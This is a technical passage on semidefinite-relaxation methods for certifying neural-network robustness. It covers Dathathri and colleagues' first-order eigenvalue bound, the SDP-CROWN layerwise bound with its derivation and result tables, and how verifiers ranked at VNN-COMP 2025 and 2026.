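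The two rates differ mainly because the size of the linear system depends on the number of constraints. If a program has about as many constraints as matrix entries, its linear system has on the order of $n^2$ rows and $n^4$ entries, which matches the higher memory estimate. The 2018 program has only 2,135 constraints for PGD-NN, which gives a system with 4.6 million entries, or about 36 megabytes. Its memory use should therefore grow at a rate closer to the lower estimate, provided the solver receives the program in this form.

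Even by the lower estimate, the relaxation is too slow for routine use on larger networks. If the running time grew with the cube of the number of activations, from 25 minutes at 1,134 activations, an example with 10,000 would take about 12 days. If it grew with the sixth power, the same example would take 22 years. Convolutional networks quickly reach such sizes because each filter produces a grid of activations. Raghunathan and colleagues noted in 2018 that the relaxation applies to convolutional networks in principle, but that standard solvers could not handle programs of that size.

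### Larger networks with a first-order method

Dathathri and colleagues avoided the interior-point method by minimizing their dual eigenvalue bound with gradient steps. Each step computes its matrix products with forward and backward passes through the network, so memory grows only linearly with the number of activations. Graphics processors can run these passes efficiently.

The tests used two convolutional architectures. CNN-A has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations, and CNN-B has about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. The networks were trained on ordinary or attacked images, without any technique to make verification easier. The table shows percentages of 500 test images, with some results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The attack's upper limit is again the percentage of images that withstood the attack, which here is PGD.

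| Network | Radius | Attack's limit | Linear program | Semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, ordinary training | 0.05 | 46.6 | 1.8 | 28.0 |
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 95.2 | 0.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 2/255 | 55.6 | 26.8 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 53.0 | 5.8 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 62.0 | 20.4 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 32.8 |

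The semidefinite bound certifies far more than the linear program on every network in the table. The linear program already works well on the network trained with a linear-programming bound, and there the semidefinite bound certified only slightly more, 80.2% against 79.4%.

The undecided share is 31 percentage points for CNN-B-Adv, compared with 13 for the smaller CNN-A-Mix, and it kept growing with network size in preliminary experiments. On small fully connected networks, the first-order bounds were only slightly worse than those of an interior-point solver, so the relaxation caused most of the gap there. The same comparison is impossible for the convolutional networks. Their larger gaps could come from the relaxation or from stopping the minimization too early, and Dathathri and colleagues say progress may require improving either one.

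The computations remain slow. On one P100 graphics processor, the step limit capped the time at about 15 minutes per instance for fully connected networks and 3 hours for convolutional ones, though most instances finished sooner. On a large convolutional network, computing an approximate eigenvector took 0.2 seconds, while the full eigendecomposition for the final certificate took 5 minutes.

Another test used a network with about 10,000 activations that reconstructs digits from a short code. The task was to prove that the squared reconstruction error stays below a threshold when the code changes by up to a given radius, measured in standard deviations of the code. Interval arithmetic could prove this for half of the 100 test cases only up to a radius of about 0.01, while the semidefinite bound could do so up to about 0.5.

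### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues use the semidefinite relaxation to tighten the linear bounds that α-CROWN propagates. Their method, SDP-CROWN, takes a formula from the relaxation of a single layer and applies it layer by layer, instead of solving a semidefinite program for each image.

Suppose that the weighted sums $a$ entering a layer lie in an $\ell_2$ ball with centre $\hat a$ and radius $\rho$, and that $c$ holds the weights with which the layer's outputs enter the margin. For any slopes $g$ and any $\lambda>0$,

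$$c^\top\max(a,0)\le g^\top a+\frac12\Big[\lambda\big(\rho^2-\|\hat a\|^2\big)+\frac1\lambda\sum_i\max\big(c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat a_i,\ g_i-\lambda\hat a_i,\ 0\big)^2\Big].$$

With the split into positive and negative parts $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the ball constraint weighted by $\tfrac12\lambda$, the expression to maximize separates into one term per unit:

$$(c_i-g_i+\lambda\hat a_i)\,u_i+(g_i-\lambda\hat a_i)\,v_i-\tfrac\lambda2\,(u_i^2+v_i^2).$$

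Since at least one of $u_i$ and $v_i$ is zero, the maximum of each term is the corresponding square in the formula, divided by $2\lambda$. Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from the dual of the semidefinite relaxation. The verifier takes the slopes $g$ from ordinary bound propagation and chooses only one more number, $\lambda$, for each layer.

If the input to the two-neuron network ranges over a disc of radius 1, the two weighted sums lie in a disc of radius $\sqrt2$. With slopes of $\tfrac12$ and the best $\lambda$, the formula gives $z_1+z_2\le x_1+1\le2$, which is the true maximum. The triangle relaxation bounds each sum separately by $\pm\sqrt2$ and gives only $z_1+z_2\le x_1+\sqrt2\le1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$. For a layer of $n$ units and a ball centred at zero, the formula's added constant can be smaller than the triangle relaxation's by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

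The gain comes from the ball constraint, which prevents the sums from all being extreme at once. SDP-CROWN is therefore designed for inputs in an $\ell_2$ ball (and extends to ellipsoids), whereas the earlier experiments used $\ell_\infty$ boxes. It also loses most of the coupling in the full lifted matrix, because each of its semidefinite conditions involves a single unit and only the shared ball constraint connects the units of a layer.

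Deeper layers also need balls, and a simple way to set their radius is to multiply the input radius by the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If six layers each stretched by a factor of 2, the radius would grow 64-fold. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to keep these factors small, aiming for networks in which two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs.

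The experiments used the first 200 test images for each of nine networks. For six of these networks, the table gives the percentage of images certified and SDP-CROWN's average time per image on one V100 graphics processor. The branch-and-bound column gives the best result from three verifiers that combine bound propagation with splitting ReLUs into cases. The Lipschitz bound is the product of the layers' stretching factors.

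| Network | Neurons | Radius | Attack's limit | SDP-CROWN | Branch and bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, MLP | 994 | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 41 | 29 |
| Digits, ConvSmall | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | 19.5 | 77.5 |
| Digits, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 (88 s) | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 (12 s) | 20 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5 | 49.5 (16 s) | 3 | 33 |
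| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 6 | 47.5 |

On the largest network, which has 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN takes little more than a minute per image and leaves only 9 percentage points undecided. Much of this success comes from the retraining, though. On the larger digit network, the Lipschitz bound alone certifies 77% of images in about a second, and SDP-CROWN adds 2.5 points. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, it adds 16 points. The results don't show how SDP-CROWN would perform on networks with ordinary training, where the stretching factors may be much larger.

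On the smallest network, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% of the images, while a solver for the full semidefinite relaxation certified 53%, almost as many as withstood the attack. The solver took 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and Chiu and colleagues could not run it on the other eight networks in reasonable time.

### Verifiers in competition

Few of the leading verifiers use semidefinite relaxations, as *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* observed in 2025. Readers can check this in the reports of the annual competition VNN-COMP, which include each team's description of its tool.

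*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools, and its descriptions of the top six do not mention a semidefinite relaxation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation, branch and bound, and cutting planes, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, combines a search over the states of the units with linear programming. The next four tools enclose the possible activations in geometric sets. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which are linear images of boxes, and NNV and nnenum use star sets, which can also include linear constraints.

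α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it in nearly the same terms, again with no semidefinite relaxation. PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA took third to sixth place. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had not competed in 2025, so the earlier descriptions don't cover it.

Huan Zhang, the faculty advisor of the α,β-CROWN team, also co-wrote SDP-CROWN, but the team's lists of underlying methods don't include SDP-CROWN in either year. One likely reason is that the competition's robustness problems typically use boxes of inputs, whereas SDP-CROWN improves the bounds for $\ell_2$ balls.

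Semidefinite methods are usually said to be absent because they require too much computation, and the 2025 paper adds a second reason, the loss of strict feasibility in deep networks. The competition's time limits make computing time decisive. The limits for all instances in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 instances. At 25 minutes per example, the 2018 program would get through 14 instances in that time. The scoring also gives as many points for a valid counterexample as for a proof, and a relaxation by itself supplies only proofs.
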